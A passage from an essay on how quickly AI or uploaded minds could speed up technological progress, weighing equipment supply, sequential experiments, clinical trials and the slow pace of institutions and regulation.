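With equipment fixed, a decade would bring between nine and 84 years' worth of progress, depending on σ, which measures how well thought replaces equipment. (The low figure is under ten because effort no longer grows by 4 percent a year.) If equipment doubles every year, the range narrows to between 81 and 111 years. So if robots could multiply as fast as Davidson and Hadshar think, σ would hardly matter.

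Yearly doubling from the first day is a generous assumption, however, because somebody has to develop the robots first, and the average chip plant takes almost two years to build. More equipment also doesn't shorten an experiment that takes a fixed time.

### People and institutions at ordinary speed

All of these models leave out the people who would have to approve, buy and use the new technology. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that the pace of AI's effects on society will depend more on human and organisational change than on the technology itself. They expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, so their argument doesn't depend on AI staying weak.

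Their example is medicine. Some people expect superintelligent AI to cure nearly all diseases soon. Others answer that AI may speed up drug discovery but not clinical trials, which take years because of regulation and the risk to patients. Kapoor and colleagues agree that trials are the obstacle, but think the discussion should go on to whether regulators could make them faster, for instance by replacing some with computer models.

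Narayanan and Kapoor had made the historical case in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. Electric generators had little visible effect on productivity for nearly forty years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station. Factory owners gained little from electric power until they rebuilt their factories around production lines and learned new ways to organise and train workers. They found out what worked by trial and error.

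Uploads might have thought of the production line much sooner, but factory owners would still have needed persuading, and they would have had to pay for new buildings and retrain their staff.

MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that institutions would fall behind. They compare a tenfold speedup in technology to keeping the usual pace with everyone awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. The US Food and Drug Administration has to announce advisory meetings at least 15 days in advance, which would feel like 41 years to a mind running at s = 1,000.

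But they doubt that slow rules would hold back industry for long, because one country could gain a great deal by dropping them. They imagine automated factories that double every two and a half years. If other countries' industry didn't grow, a country with 1 percent of the world's industry would need between six and seven doublings to match the rest combined, which would take about 17 years, or seven if each doubling took one year. Competition would therefore put pressure on slow institutions, but hardly any in the first few years. The country would also have to import machines and materials from places that still had their old rules.

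### Limits on research and limits on its use

A delay slows research when it keeps researchers from learning something they need. Slow institutions don't always do this. If regulators take five years to approve a finished design, the designers can spend those years on the next one.

| Limit | Does it slow research? | Does it slow use? |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments that must run in sequence | yes | only by delaying the discovery |
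| Laboratory equipment and computing power | yes | only where users need the same machines |
| Supply of robots and factories | yes, through the supply of equipment | yes |
| Clinical trials | yes | yes |
| Approval of finished products | very little | yes |
| Building permits | yes, for new laboratories and plants | yes |
| Firms and workers changing their habits | only where researchers learn from users | yes |

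Clinical trials belong in both columns because they are experiments as well as a legal requirement. Even if a government abolished the requirement, researchers would still have to wait to see whether patients got better.

Self-driving cars are a similar case. Narayanan and Kapoor compare them with AlphaZero, a program that learned chess in hours by playing against itself. The cars also improved through practice, but their developers needed more than twenty years, because safety limited how much driving they could risk at each stage. The research depended on that driving, so they couldn't finish it before putting cars on the road. The same goes for economic policy, which governments can test only on the people it affects.

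Better computers and algorithms depend less on public acceptance than most technologies do, because the researchers are among the first users. An AI company can adopt a better training method the day its researchers find one, and uploads could move onto better chips without waiting for anyone else to want them. But the plant that makes the chips would still need a permit and a connection to the power grid.
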